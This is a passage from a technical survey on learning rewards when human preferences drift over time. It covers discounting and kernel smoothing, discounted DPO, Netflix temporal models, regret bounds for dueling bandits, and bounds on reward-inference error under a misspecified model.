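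Discounting has a small advantage here. The best discount, about 0.89, has a typical error of 0.15. In the long run, discounting is the best possible way to weight past answers when the gap follows a random walk. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements, converges to the same exponential weights. The straight line does badly and would miss today's gap by about 0.35 if fitted to a year of this random walk.

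None of these rules suits preferences that follow a recurring cycle. If a person's taste changes with the seasons, last December's answers are a better guide to this December than last summer's, but any rule that discounts answers by age alone gives last summer's more weight.

### Tracing the whole curve

The dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which each option's reward is a curve over time, extends the window to many options and to any date, not only today. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, estimate these curves by kernel smoothing:

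1. Pick a time t and weight every comparison by how close it is to t. In their tests the weights follow a bell curve whose width h, the bandwidth, plays the role of the window.
2. Add up the weighted wins for each pair and fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to them.
3. Repeat for other values of t.

Smoothing also makes an estimate possible on dates when a separate fit would fail Ford's condition for a finite solution, for instance because an option lost every comparison that week. A bell curve gives every comparison in the record some weight at every date, so only the record as a whole has to meet the condition.

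Bong and colleagues estimate a pseudo-true parameter that moves with the choice probabilities, and they don't assume that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. They consider N options with at least T comparisons per pair, and limit how fast the choice probabilities can change. They choose a bandwidth h of order (log N/(NT))^(1/3) and prove that the error is of the same order. As in the trend formula, the cube root appears because the bias grows in proportion to h and the variance in proportion to 1/h. The proof also requires the comparisons near each date to cover the pairs evenly, so it doesn't apply to the earlier schedule, in which some pairs are compared in spring and others in summer.

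*A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* reaches a faster rate by assuming smoother curves. A kernel centred on t averages answers from before and after t, so a steady trend cancels out and only the curvature leaves a bias, of order h². With n options and M comparisons per pair, the error is of order √(1/(nMh)) + h². The best bandwidth h is of order (nM)^(−1/5), so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data instead of eight times. But the theorem covers only dates strictly inside the collection period. At the end of the record, there are no later answers to offset the earlier ones, so estimating today's preference with a plain kernel average again leaves a bias proportional to h.

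The spectral method also replaces maximum likelihood with a random process that takes less computation. The process jumps between options, and the chance of a jump from i to j is proportional to the smoothed share of comparisons that j won against i. In a Bradley-Terry model, the long-run share of time spent at each option is proportional to e^(reward), so the rewards can be computed from these shares. When a new comparison arrives, a few matrix operations update the estimates.

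### Tests on simulated and real records

Bong and colleagues simulated 50 teams over 50 time points, with one game per pair at each point. Kernel smoothing ranked teams an average of 2.29 positions from their true rank, compared with 3.75 for separate fits at each time point. When the games didn't follow a Bradley-Terry model, the figures were 5.48 and 10.70. These results show the danger of using too little data, but not the danger of using too much. The better rankings hardly improved predictions of single games. Both methods had an error rate of 37% in the first simulation and 49% in the second.

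Bong and colleagues choose the bandwidth by leaving out one comparison at a time, fitting the model to the rest, and keeping the bandwidth that best predicts the omitted results. This works well for tracing past preferences, but it lets the model use comparisons from both before and after the one it predicts. A deployed system has only earlier comparisons, so a fairer test is to predict each batch from the ones before it.

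The spectral paper runs such a test on professional basketball. It starts from seven seasons of games and predicts each game of the next three seasons from the results up to that point.

| Bandwidth | Winners predicted, spectral method | Winners predicted, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seasons | 63.0% | 62.4% |
| 0.5 seasons | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| 1 season | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| 1.5 seasons | 61.7% | 61.9% |
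| No weighting by date | 59.3% | 59.5% |

Elo, which updates ratings after each game and here also used the margin of victory, reached 63.6% accuracy. Three seasons have 3,690 games, so the standard error of each figure is about 0.8 percentage points. That is too large to distinguish the best bandwidths from one another or from Elo, but pooling all the data is clearly less accurate. A tenfold range of bandwidths gives nearly the same accuracy, consistent with the flat minimum that the trend formula suggests. However, team strengths are not preferences, and a league's fixed schedule spreads data more evenly than most annotation projects do.

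### Discounting when training a chatbot

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to DPO, which trains a chatbot directly on comparisons. Ordinary DPO adds up −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons and adjusts the chatbot to make the total small. Here r is an implicit reward: λ times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained chatbot is to give an answer than the original one. In their version, non-stationary DPO, a comparison from time step t contributes

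−γ^(T − t − 1) · ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where T is the present step. Comparisons from the latest step have weight 1, and as γ approaches 1 the method becomes ordinary DPO. The earlier results about mixtures still apply to this loss, with discounted shares of the data in place of plain ones. Son and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward that a system loses by acting on the estimate.

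In their simplest experiment, which doesn't involve a chatbot, a policy chooses among 16 actions based on eight features. Each of 100 time steps supplies 20 comparisons. For the first 33 steps, only the odd-numbered features matter. Over the next 33, the weight shifts gradually to the even-numbered features, and it stays there for the remaining steps. The test uses 100 comparisons from step 101, and the results are averages over ten runs.

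Ordinary DPO did worst. Discounting and sliding windows of 33 or 50 steps did much better and reached similar final accuracy, though discounting needed fewer training steps. A window of only 10 steps also did well eventually but learned slowly, while windows long enough to include conflicting preferences did worse. Discounting kept its accuracy above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, which the formula above converts to effective lengths of 3 to 66 steps. Such a wide range worked on this task because the preference had been stable for the last 34 steps.

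The other experiments fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. One used survey answers from different countries. The labels followed opinion in the United States for the first 33 steps, then shifted linearly towards opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and stayed there for the last 33. Son and colleagues kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points, and tested on questions outside the training data. With γ = 0.95, the discounted method ranked more than 60% of the test pairs correctly, compared with around 55% for the methods that ignore dates. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the gap as nearly ten points.

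In another experiment, one reward model (PairRM) labelled the comparisons up to a certain step, and another (ArmoRM) labelled the rest. The researchers switched models at step 51, 66 or 81, and varied the share of comparisons on which the two models disagreed from 50% to 100%. They trained on 10,000 comparisons and tested on 500 labelled by ArmoRM.

| Step of the switch | New labels' share of the record | New labels' share of the weight |
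|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

After a switch at step 81, four fifths of the data reflects the old preference, but discounting gives the new preference most of the weight. Consistent with this, the discounted method stayed above 50% accuracy throughout, while ordinary DPO increasingly learned the old preference as the switch came later and as the two models disagreed more.

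The gap reached 20 percentage points in this experiment and in a similar one where the labels switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score. When that switch was gradual, the gap was more than ten points. Son and colleagues report that the two methods did about equally well when disagreement was milder, on 70% of comparisons or fewer. Discounting matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift.

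Son and colleagues tried the simpler approach of adding the date to the prompt, so that it is no longer hidden context, and found no meaningful improvement over ordinary DPO on the country opinions. This may be because the chatbot would have to learn from the labels how each preference changes with the step number, and then apply this to step 101, which never appeared in training. Discounting builds in the assumption that recent answers are more relevant, so the chatbot doesn't have to learn it.

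All of this drift is simulated, and the simulations suit the method because preferences never return to an earlier state and always settle well before the test. In the experiment with helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues also set γ = 1 − ln(100)/(100 − s), where s is the step of the switch. This formula gives answers from the time of the switch less than 1% of the weight of the latest ones, but it requires knowing when the switch happened. A company with real data would have to find γ by testing predictions, as in the basketball example.

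### Netflix, where discounting hurt

The best-known evidence against discounting comes from more than 100 million dated ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) tried many rates of exponential decay on two kinds of model. Predictions improved as the decay became milder and were best with no decay, even though customers' tastes changed and the test ratings came later than each customer's training ratings. Koren gives no accuracy figures for this result.

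The trade-off between bias and variance partly explains this. The best window is longer when answers are scarce, and a typical customer rated films on only about 40 different days. If the person in the trend example answered one comparison a week instead of 20 a day, the best window would grow from 16 days to 82. It would contain only 12 answers, and the typical error would be 0.71. No choice of window can make an estimate from so little data accurate, so a recommender also has to learn from other customers.

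Old ratings remain valuable even after people's tastes change. If many people gave two films similar ratings within the same week in 2001, that is still good evidence in 2005 that the films appeal to the same people. Down-weighting old ratings to discount outdated tastes would also discard this information about the films.

Koren instead gives each quantity its own way of changing:

- A film's general popularity has a stable part and a correction for each period of about ten weeks.
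- A customer's general generosity has a stable part, a gradual drift, and a correction for each single day.
- A customer's taste has the same three parts for every hidden dimension of taste, such as a liking for action films.
- A film's own characteristics stay fixed.

The model fits all of these together to the whole record and weights old and new prediction errors equally. Koren measures accuracy by root-mean-square error in stars.

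| Model | Without dates | With dates |
|---|---|---|
| General popularity and generosity only | 0.9799 | 0.9605 |
| Hidden dimensions of taste (200) | 0.8911 | 0.8799 |
| Similarity between films | 0.9002 | 0.8885 |

The last two improvements are only about 1.3%, but gains in this contest were hard to achieve. A model that used dates and had 10 hidden dimensions (0.8971) beat a simpler one without dates that had 200 (0.9009). Communications of the ACM (2009) reported that the work helped its author's team pass the 10% target.

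Lasting drift accounts for less of the first improvement than single-day effects do. Letting popularity change over time lowered the error from 0.9799 to 0.9771, and adding a gradual drift in each customer's generosity lowered it to 0.9731. Adding single-day corrections then lowered it to 0.9605. A customer's ratings on the same day tend to cluster around one value, perhaps because of mood, because one rating influences the next, or because someone else in the household is using the account. With a short window, these daily fluctuations would have shifted the estimate as if they were changes in taste.

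Koren does use exponential decay in the model based on similarity between films. A customer's rating of one film counts for less in predicting their rating of another if the two ratings are far apart in time, and the model learns a separate rate of decay for each customer. Errors in predicting old ratings still count as much in training as errors in predicting recent ones, and Koren argues against reducing their weight even for customers whose tastes change quickly.

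The Netflix result is consistent with the chatbot experiments. In those experiments, whole blocks of labels reversed and each time step had plenty of data, so the old labels were mostly misleading. On Netflix, much of what the models had to learn never changed.

### Forgetting only what has changed

A single discount for the whole reward function is wasteful if only part of it drifts. Suppose a reward has ten weights, each with as much data as the gap in the trend example, and only one drifts. If all ten must share the same window, the best length is 34 days and the squared errors add up to 0.088. Using a 16-day window for the drifting weight and the whole year for the other nine reduces the total to 0.024.

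*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) develops this idea for a system that chooses which of several chatbot answers to show and receives a rating only for that answer. Its example is a user who once wanted concise answers and now wants detailed ones, but cares about accuracy as much as before. A small neural network describes each combination of user and answer by 128 learned features and predicts the rating. The system also tracks the uncertainty of its predictions in each direction of this feature space, and it more often shows answers whose predicted ratings are uncertain.

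Normally, each rating can only reduce the system's uncertainty. If the user's preference then changes, the uncertainty stays low even though the prediction is outdated, so the system is unlikely to try anything else. PEARL raises the uncertainty again when a prediction's error exceeds the running average for that user. It does so only in the direction of the features involved, in proportion to the squared error, and never above the starting level.

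Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy compare this with forgetting at the same rate in every direction. If preferences shift in s of d directions, uniform forgetting must add d/s times as much total uncertainty to produce the same increase in those s directions. With d = 128 and s = 5, the factor is about 25. The exact ratio assumes that the system was about equally uncertain in all directions beforehand. Otherwise, the ratio can be smaller.

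The researchers tested the method on PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 language models, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. After training the model, they reversed the ratings of half the users, so that each one's favourite answer became their least favourite. The table gives average ratings over 20 runs.

| Method | Average rating of the chosen answers |
|---|---|
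| PEARL | 0.641 |
| The same, without restoring uncertainty | 0.616 |
| Always choosing the answer with the best prediction | 0.601 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| No updates after the reversal | 0.541 |

A discount of 0.99 per observation scored 0.06 below PEARL. Without any reversal, PEARL scored 0.681 and always choosing the best prediction scored 0.684, so PEARL's extra caution lowered the score by only 0.003.

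However, the test doesn't quite match the motivating example, because it changes everything half the users want by reversing their ratings, and leaves the other half the same. It shows that forgetting about some users and not others helps, but it is weaker evidence about forgetting only some of one person's preferences. PEARL also restores uncertainty only to decide which answers to try. The network itself retrains on an ordinary sliding window of at most the latest 2,000 ratings, all weighted equally.

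## What acting on an out-of-date reward costs

An out-of-date reward causes a loss only when it leads a system to choose a worse option. The total loss depends on how fast preferences change compared with how fast the system adjusts to them.

### Regret against a moving benchmark

Regret is the reward a system misses relative to some benchmark. Suppose the system picks option a_t at each step t from 1 to T. Static regret compares it with the single option that was best over the whole period:

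static regret = max over a of Σ r_t(a) − Σ r_t(a_t).

Dynamic regret compares it with the best option at every step:

dynamic regret = Σ [ max over a of r_t(a) − r_t(a_t) ].

If the running example is spread over 100 decisions, a system that always offers A has zero static regret, because A is the best single option. Its dynamic regret is 2 for each of the last 25 decisions, or 50 in total. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives a simpler case, in which two options swap places halfway through. Always choosing the same option then produces almost no static regret, but dynamic regret grows in proportion to T.

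No system can keep dynamic regret low if preferences may change without limit, since they could always turn against whatever the system is about to choose. Theorists therefore assume a variation budget V, an upper limit on

Σ max over a of |r_(t+1)(a) − r_t(a)|.

Each term is the largest change in any option's reward from one step to the next. In the running example, the gap between A's and B's rewards changes by 4. If A's reward falls from 1 to −1 while B's rises from −1 to 1, the switch uses up a budget of 2. If A's reward falls by 4 while B's stays the same, it uses up 4. Comparisons can't distinguish these two cases, and both lead to the same regret, so one may as well use the smaller figure.

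### From reward error to lost reward

Suppose a system's estimate r̂ is within ε of the true reward for every option. The system picks the option a with the highest estimate, but the option with the highest true reward is a*.

1. The true reward of a* is at most r̂(a*) + ε.
2. The true reward of a is at least r̂(a) − ε.
3. The loss r(a*) − r(a) is therefore at most r̂(a*) − r̂(a) + 2ε.
4. The system picked a, so r̂(a) is at least as high as r̂(a*), and the loss is at most 2ε.

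The loss can come close to the limit when two options have true rewards of ε and −ε, and their estimated rewards are both near zero but slightly higher for the worse option.

Suppose the system knows the reward perfectly, but Δ steps late. At step t it acts on r_(t−Δ), so its error for any option is at most the sum of the changes over the last Δ steps. Each change contributes to the error on at most Δ steps, those between the change and the system learning of it. The changes total at most V, so the errors total at most ΔV and the regret is at most 2ΔV.

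Averaging over the recent past causes a similar delay. *BECON* (2026) studies systems that pursue several objectives whose weights drift. It proves that a history of L steps is out of date on average by at most (L + 1)/2 times the largest change per step.

A shorter history is less out of date but contains fewer answers. If every step supplies the same number of answers, the sampling error from Δ steps of data is proportional to 1/√Δ, which adds up to T/√Δ over T decisions. Leaving out constant factors, the regret is at most about

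ΔV + T/√Δ.

The two terms are equal when Δ = (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then V^(1/3) · T^(2/3). For T = 1,000 and V = 1, the history is 100 steps long and the regret is of order 100, or 0.1 per decision. Over 8,000 steps with the same V, the regret per decision halves to 0.05. If V grows in proportion to T, the regret per decision stays constant, at a level proportional to the cube root of the drift rate. The typical error under a steady trend was also proportional to this cube root.

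Choosing Δ requires a value for V, but a rough guess is enough here too, because a guess wrong by a factor of eight in either direction raises the sum of the two terms by at most 67%.

### Whether a cleverer method could do better

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. They studied a multi-armed bandit, in which a system repeatedly picks one of K options and sees a noisy reward between 0 and 1 for that option only. For any method, some sequence of rewards within the budget produces regret of at least a constant times (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

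The proof constructs such a sequence by dividing the period into blocks of Δ steps. In each block, one randomly chosen option is better than the rest by about 1/√Δ. That advantage is too small to detect reliably within Δ steps, and whatever the system has learned about it is useless once the block ends. The system loses about √Δ per block, or T/√Δ in total. Shorter blocks would increase the total loss, but they also use up more of the budget V. The shortest blocks the budget allows are about (T/V)^(2/3) steps long, the same as the best history length above.

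Besbes and colleagues also describe a method that nearly reaches this limit. It runs Exp3, a standard algorithm that chooses randomly but favours options that have done well, and restarts it at regular intervals. Within each block, the best single option loses at most 2Δ times the block's variation compared with choosing the best option at every step, and Exp3 loses about √(ΔK log K) compared with that single option. Summing over blocks gives the same two terms as before. For a recommender, *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) derives a bound that is also the sum of two terms, a history length times the total variation and a sampling term.

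In simulations with two options and V = 3, the regret of the restarting method grew as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. The fit was poorer when the budget V grew in proportion to √T, with a measured exponent of 0.92 against a predicted 0.83. The horizons of 3,000 to 40,000 steps may have been too short for the long-run rate to appear.

If preferences don't change, regret can grow as slowly as √T. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) proves a bound of this order for a language model that keeps collecting comparisons under a fixed reward. For a million decisions, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. Besbes and colleagues note that √T is also achievable when the best option changes only a fixed number of times. For a given budget of change, regret is therefore worst when the change is spread over many shifts that are each too small to notice.

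### A preference that slowly reverses

Suppose the gap between A and B falls evenly from +2 to −2 over 100 steps, so B is better after step 50. A system that still chooses A loses 0.04 at step 51, 0.08 at step 52, and so on up to 2 at step 100.

A reward frozen at the start ranks A first throughout. The losses form a triangle with a base of 50 steps and a height of 2, so they total about 50 units.

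Refitting the reward at every step to all past data, with equal weights, hardly helps. At step 80, for example, the data contain 50 steps at which the person preferred A and 30 at which they preferred B, and the early preferences for A were stronger than any of the later ones for B. The fit ranks A first until step 100, when the two halves of the data cancel out, so it also loses about 50 units.

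A reward that is 10 steps behind switches to B at step 60. By then the gap is only −0.4, so the loss is ½ × 10 × 0.4, or 2 units. The loss grows with the square of the delay, so a 20-step delay would lead to a loss of 8 units. The general bound 2ΔV allows a loss of up to 40 units for a 10-step delay. The bound is loose here because the reward is out of date at every step, but the ranking is wrong at only ten.

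These figures ignore sampling error. If the system sees one comparison per step and fits the gap to a sliding window, it will switch to B too early or too late. An error of e in the estimated gap shifts the switch by e/v steps, where v is the drift per step, and causes a loss of e²/(2v), so the expected loss is the mean squared error divided by 2v. For v = 0.04, the best window is 17 steps. The expected loss is then about 4.4 units, two thirds of it from sampling error.

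Stretching the same reversal over 800 steps would double this loss, because the gap would stay near zero for longer. The worst-case rate would quadruple, because it allows for the best option to keep changing, but here that option changes only once.

### When the system sees only comparisons

In a dueling bandit, the system shows two options at each step and observes only which one the person prefers, not a numerical reward. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, derived the first dynamic regret bounds for this problem that are optimal up to logarithmic factors. The best option at each step is the Condorcet winner, which beats every other option more than half the time. If it beats the two options shown with probabilities p and q, the regret for that step is (p + q − 1)/2. In the last quarter of the running example,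 showing A twice gives a regret of 0.38.

If the period divides into S stretches, each with constant preferences, Saha and Gupta's algorithm has a regret of order √(SKT) when it is given S in advance, and S·√(KT) when it isn't. If preferences instead change gradually, by a total of at most V, the regret is of order V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3). This is the same as for numerical rewards, so seeing only the winner of each comparison doesn't change the rate.

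The algorithm runs two copies of Exp3 against each other, and each tries to pick options that beat the other's. After every step, the algorithm gives every option a small share of the total weight, so an option that did badly under the old preferences can recover quickly. In simulations with gradually changing preferences, an older algorithm with no guarantee against a moving benchmark did about as well.

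V and regret are both measured in units of probability here, which hides the strength of preferences. A switch from +2 to −2 uses 0.76 of the budget, while a switch from +20 to −20 uses only 1.00. No decision can add more than 0.5 to regret, even if the person loses 50 units of reward. Low regret in these units therefore doesn't rule out a large loss of reward when a few decisions matter far more than the rest, as for the student who needs information about aid in only one month of the year.

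Counting every change in preferences can also make the problem look harder than it is. Kleine Buening and Saha give an example with three options. The first beats each of the others with probability 0.55 at every step, so it is always the best, but the preference between the other two reverses at every step. These reversals make S and V grow in proportion to T, so the bounds above give no useful guarantee.

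The ANACONDA algorithm has a regret of order K·√(ST), where S counts only the stretches between changes of the best option, and it doesn't need S as an input. It drops an option once another has clearly beaten it over some stretch of time. At random times it brings dropped options back for a while, in "replays", in case preferences have changed. Ruling out every option indicates that the best one has changed, so the algorithm then starts again.

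All these results assume a finite list of options. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) covers options that vary continuously by converting comparisons into approximate gradients that existing algorithms can use.

### Why a Borda winner is harder to follow

A Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, each option's average probability of beating the others. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, proved that regret measured in Borda counts has to grow faster, for a reason that applies even when preferences are fixed.

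Suppose half of the K options are good and half are bad. Good options tie with one another and beat bad ones 90% of the time, except for one good option that beats bad ones with probability 0.9 + ε. That option has the highest Borda count, but comparisons among the good options can't identify it because they all end in ties. The system has to keep comparing good options with bad ones, which adds about 0.2 to the regret each time. It needs about 1/ε² such comparisons for each good option, so the search adds regret of about K/ε² in total. Not searching adds about ε per step, or Tε over T steps. The worst ε makes these two totals equal, and the regret is then of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

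The system loses less while searching for a Condorcet winner because that winner beats its closest rivals directly, so the system can find it by comparing good options with one another.

With S stretches of constant preferences, the system repeats this search S times, with T/S steps each time, which gives the Borda rate in the table. Under a variation budget, the worst-case sequence of rewards again consists of many small changes. Suk and Agarwal also give an algorithm whose regret matches the lower bounds up to logarithmic factors without knowing S or V.

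| What the system observes, and the standard | Fixed preferences | S stretches | Variation budget V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, Condorcet winner | √(KT) | √(SKT) | V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |
| Comparisons, Borda winner | K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | S^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | V^(1/4) · K^(1/4) · T^(3/4) |

Ignoring constant factors, the last column is about 0.02 per step for the Condorcet winner and 0.06 for the Borda winner when K = 10, V = 1 and there are a million steps. In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025) found that T^(2/3) is also the best possible order for Borda regret when each pair shown can affect the situation that follows. That dependence adds a factor of H^(1/3) over episodes of H steps.

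Standard reward models don't necessarily incur the larger loss. If choices at each moment fit the Bradley-Terry model, options that tie with each other have equal rewards and must do equally well against the bad ones, so the hard case can't arise. The Borda winner and the Condorcet winner are then the same option. The larger loss is a risk when the answers at any one moment mix different people or criteria, as they do in most large annotation projects.

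### A guarantee for training on an archive

Bandit algorithms learn while they act. A company more often trains a chatbot on an archive of comparisons and then releases it. Son and colleagues prove a bound for this case, using their discounted version of DPO. They measure regret only at the present step T: the expected reward of the best policy under today's preferences, minus that of the trained policy. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, it is at most of order

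d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and B is a variation budget for the d weights on those features. The discount factor is

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)).

In the simplest experiment, with eight features and 100 time steps, the weights move a total distance of about 3.1. The formula then gives γ ≈ 0.94, within the range that worked well in practice.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

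- The policy is log-linear, which means that an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features.
- Features, weights and rewards all have fixed upper limits, and the weights sum to zero so that only one set of weights matches each policy.
- The analyst knows B in advance.
- The number of comparisons at every past time step lies between two fixed positive limits, so n grows in proportion to T.
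- The original model's answers vary in every feature direction. If all its answers were equally brief, for instance, no comparison could reveal how much people value brevity.

With fixed preferences, the bound for standard methods of learning from an archive shrinks as n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it. At n^(−1/4), halving it takes sixteen times as much. The rate is slower because the discount gives substantial weight only to about the latest 1/(1 − γ) steps, a number that grows as √T. Ignoring constant factors, an archive of a million comparisons therefore counts for about as much as a thousand fresh ones. The discount's window is shorter than steady drift requires, and balancing lag against sampling error, as above, would give a rate of about n^(−1/3).

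A bound is uninformative if it exceeds the largest possible loss. If we set that loss and all constants to 1, Son and colleagues' bound is uninformative until the number of comparisons, n, exceeds d⁴B². That threshold is about 40,000 comparisons for their simplest experiment, which used 2,000. For a language model with d = 4,000 features and B = 1, it is about 2.6 × 10^14. The theorem therefore can't explain why discounting worked in their experiments.

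More data doesn't always help, either. Because n grows only as time passes, a fixed B means preferences change more and more slowly. If they drift at a constant speed instead, B grows in proportion to n, and the bound rises as n^(1/4). This rise comes partly from how Son and colleagues simplify their result. The separate terms in the theorem add up to d^(1/4) · B^(1/4) · n^(−1/4) + d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/2), which levels off under constant drift.

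More seriously, the theorem fails for some patterns of change that its assumptions allow. Suppose preferences stay fixed throughout the archive, then jump by B just before the present step. The total change is within the budget, and every past step has data. But no comparison reflects the new preferences, so the regret stays the same however large n is, whereas the theorem implies that it should shrink towards zero. One step of the proof works if the changes are spread evenly over time but not if they come at the end, so the bound is best read as a result about gradual drift.

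Even then, it covers only the moment of release. If preferences keep drifting, the chatbot goes out of date just as the frozen reward does in the worked example.

### What a budget leaves out

A variation budget limits the total change but not its direction. The table shows four ways the gap between A and B can change by a total of 4 over 100 steps when A starts ahead.

| Path of the gap | Loss with a frozen reward | Loss with a reward 10 steps behind |
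|---|---|---|
| Falls evenly from +2 to −2 | 50 | 2 |
| Jumps from +2 to −2 after step 75 | 50 | 20 |
| Moves between +2 and +1 four times | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between +0.22 and −0.22 every 10 steps | 11 | 20 |

In the third row the budget is just as large, but an outdated reward causes no loss because the best option never changes. In the last row the delayed reward does worse than the frozen one because it always catches up just as the preference reverses again. A known budget therefore puts an upper limit on the loss, but it doesn't show whether updating the reward is worthwhile.

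The budget also doesn't depend on why preferences changed. A change can use up the same amount of it whether the person learned something new or a recommender wore them down.

Using dynamic regret also assumes that current preferences are the right standard. Son and colleagues explicitly treat present preferences as the most important. Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for junk food. Each time it refuses her a burger she craves, its dynamic regret goes up, while an assistant that always gave in would have zero regret. Whether her current preference should be the standard is a separate question, and it is harder to answer if the assistant helped cause the craving.

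One alternative is to treat changes in preferences as error. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) assumes a single ideal set of preferences and a limit on how far the feedback may deviate from it in total. Using more sources of feedback averages out random noise, but the loss from the accumulated deviation remains. In the running example, if the ideal matched the person's preferences in the first nine months, feedback from the last three would count as corrupted data, and continuing to offer A would be correct by this standard.

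## How wrong an inferred reward can be

Ignoring changes in preferences is one of many ways a model of human behaviour can be wrong. The model may also ignore that people plan badly, misjudge their surroundings and give too much weight to the near future. No model will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong inferred reward or a completely wrong one.

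Two papers on how wrong an inferred reward can be reach very different conclusions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are mostly optimistic, while Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are not. Neither paper covers preferences that change over time, so every application to drift below is an extrapolation.

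### A nearly correct model with a very wrong result

Hong and colleagues describe a reward by one or more numbers θ, such as the reward for reaching a goal. A program uses a model of how people with reward θ behave, which differs somewhat from how they really behave. It fits θ to a record of actions by maximum likelihood. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the model as the KL divergence between the true and the modelled behaviour, and the error in the reward as the squared distance between the fitted θ and the true one.

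Their first result is that a small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. It applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any assumed model, any record of actions and any small number ε, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within a divergence of ε of the model, in every situation and for every reward, and for whom each recorded action was the most likely one. Yet the squared error in the fitted reward is more than half of the largest possible error.

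The proof constructs this person in three steps.

1. Draw a tiny interval around each recorded action.
2. Choose a reward far from the fitted one, and make it the person's true reward.
3. Let the person behave exactly as the model predicts, except that under this one reward they are unusually fond of the actions inside the intervals.

The intervals are so small that the person rarely picks an action inside them, which keeps the divergence low. But every recorded action lies inside one, so the true reward explains the record best. A program that doesn't account for the quirk fits a different reward instead.

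Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the record exactly and the record isn't typical of what the person would do. The construction also fails for choices between two options, because a divergence of at most 0.01 keeps the person's choice probability within about 7 percentage points of the model's.

### A bound on the error

Their main result is more hopeful. Under certain assumptions,

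expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the KL divergence between the true and the assumed behaviour. They evaluate D at the true reward only, and average it over the situations the person actually encounters. Because the squared error is proportional to D, halving the error itself takes a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. Hong and colleagues interpret this to mean that an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises can't become more attractive again as θ rises further. They give an exception in a small grid world, where moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

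The published proof has a gap because it drops a term as if it were a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The term compares the two models at the fitted reward, but the data come from the true reward, so the term can have either sign. With unlimited data, a shorter argument avoids the problem using only the curvature of the assumed model.

1. Let L(θ) be the average, over all the choices, of minus the log-probability that the assumed model gives them. The fitted value θ̂ minimises L.
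2. L has zero slope at θ̂ and curves upwards by at least c everywhere, so L(θ) ≥ L(θ̂) + (c/2)(θ − θ̂)² for every other θ.
3. L(θ) equals a constant plus D(θ), the KL divergence between the data and the model's predictions at θ. Therefore D(θ) − D(θ̂) ≥ (c/2)(θ − θ̂)².
4. D(θ̂) can't be negative, so (θ − θ̂)² ≤ (2/c) · D(θ).

This argument also holds if the person has had more than one reward. The data can come from any mixture of preferences, and θ can be any value that interests us, including today's gap.

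### The bound in the running example

In the Bradley-Terry model, the curvature is p(1 − p), the same quantity used earlier to measure the information in one comparison. It approaches zero as the gap grows, so no single c works for all gaps, and the analyst has to assume that the gaps fall within a limited range. For gaps between −2 and 2, c is 0.105.

With today's gap of −2, the person would pick A 12% of the time, but in the pooled data they pick it 69% of the time. The divergence D is 0.89, so the bound on the squared error is 2/0.105 × 0.89, or 16.9. The actual squared error is (0.80 + 2)², or 7.85. The bound is correct but useless here, because the squared difference between two gaps from −2 to 2 is at most 16.

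The bound works better when less of the data comes from the old preference. The next table shows results for different values of that share. Its last two columns are square roots, so they are in the same units as the gap.

| Share of old data | Fitted gap | Divergence from today's preference | Largest error the bound allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.68 | 0.006 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
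| 25% | −0.80 | 0.13 | 1.56 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.43 | 2.87 | 2.00 |
| 75% | +0.80 | 0.89 | 4.11 | 2.80 |

With 5% old data, the bound is nearly exact. When less than about a third of the data is old, the bound guarantees the correct ranking, because the error it allows is smaller than today's gap of 2. But the ranking stays correct until half the data is old.

The same fit is much closer to the person's average gap of +1.0. Measured against that average, the divergence is 0.004, the bound on the squared error is 0.08, and the actual squared error is 0.04. The theorem gives a useful guarantee about the average preference, which differs from the person's current preference.

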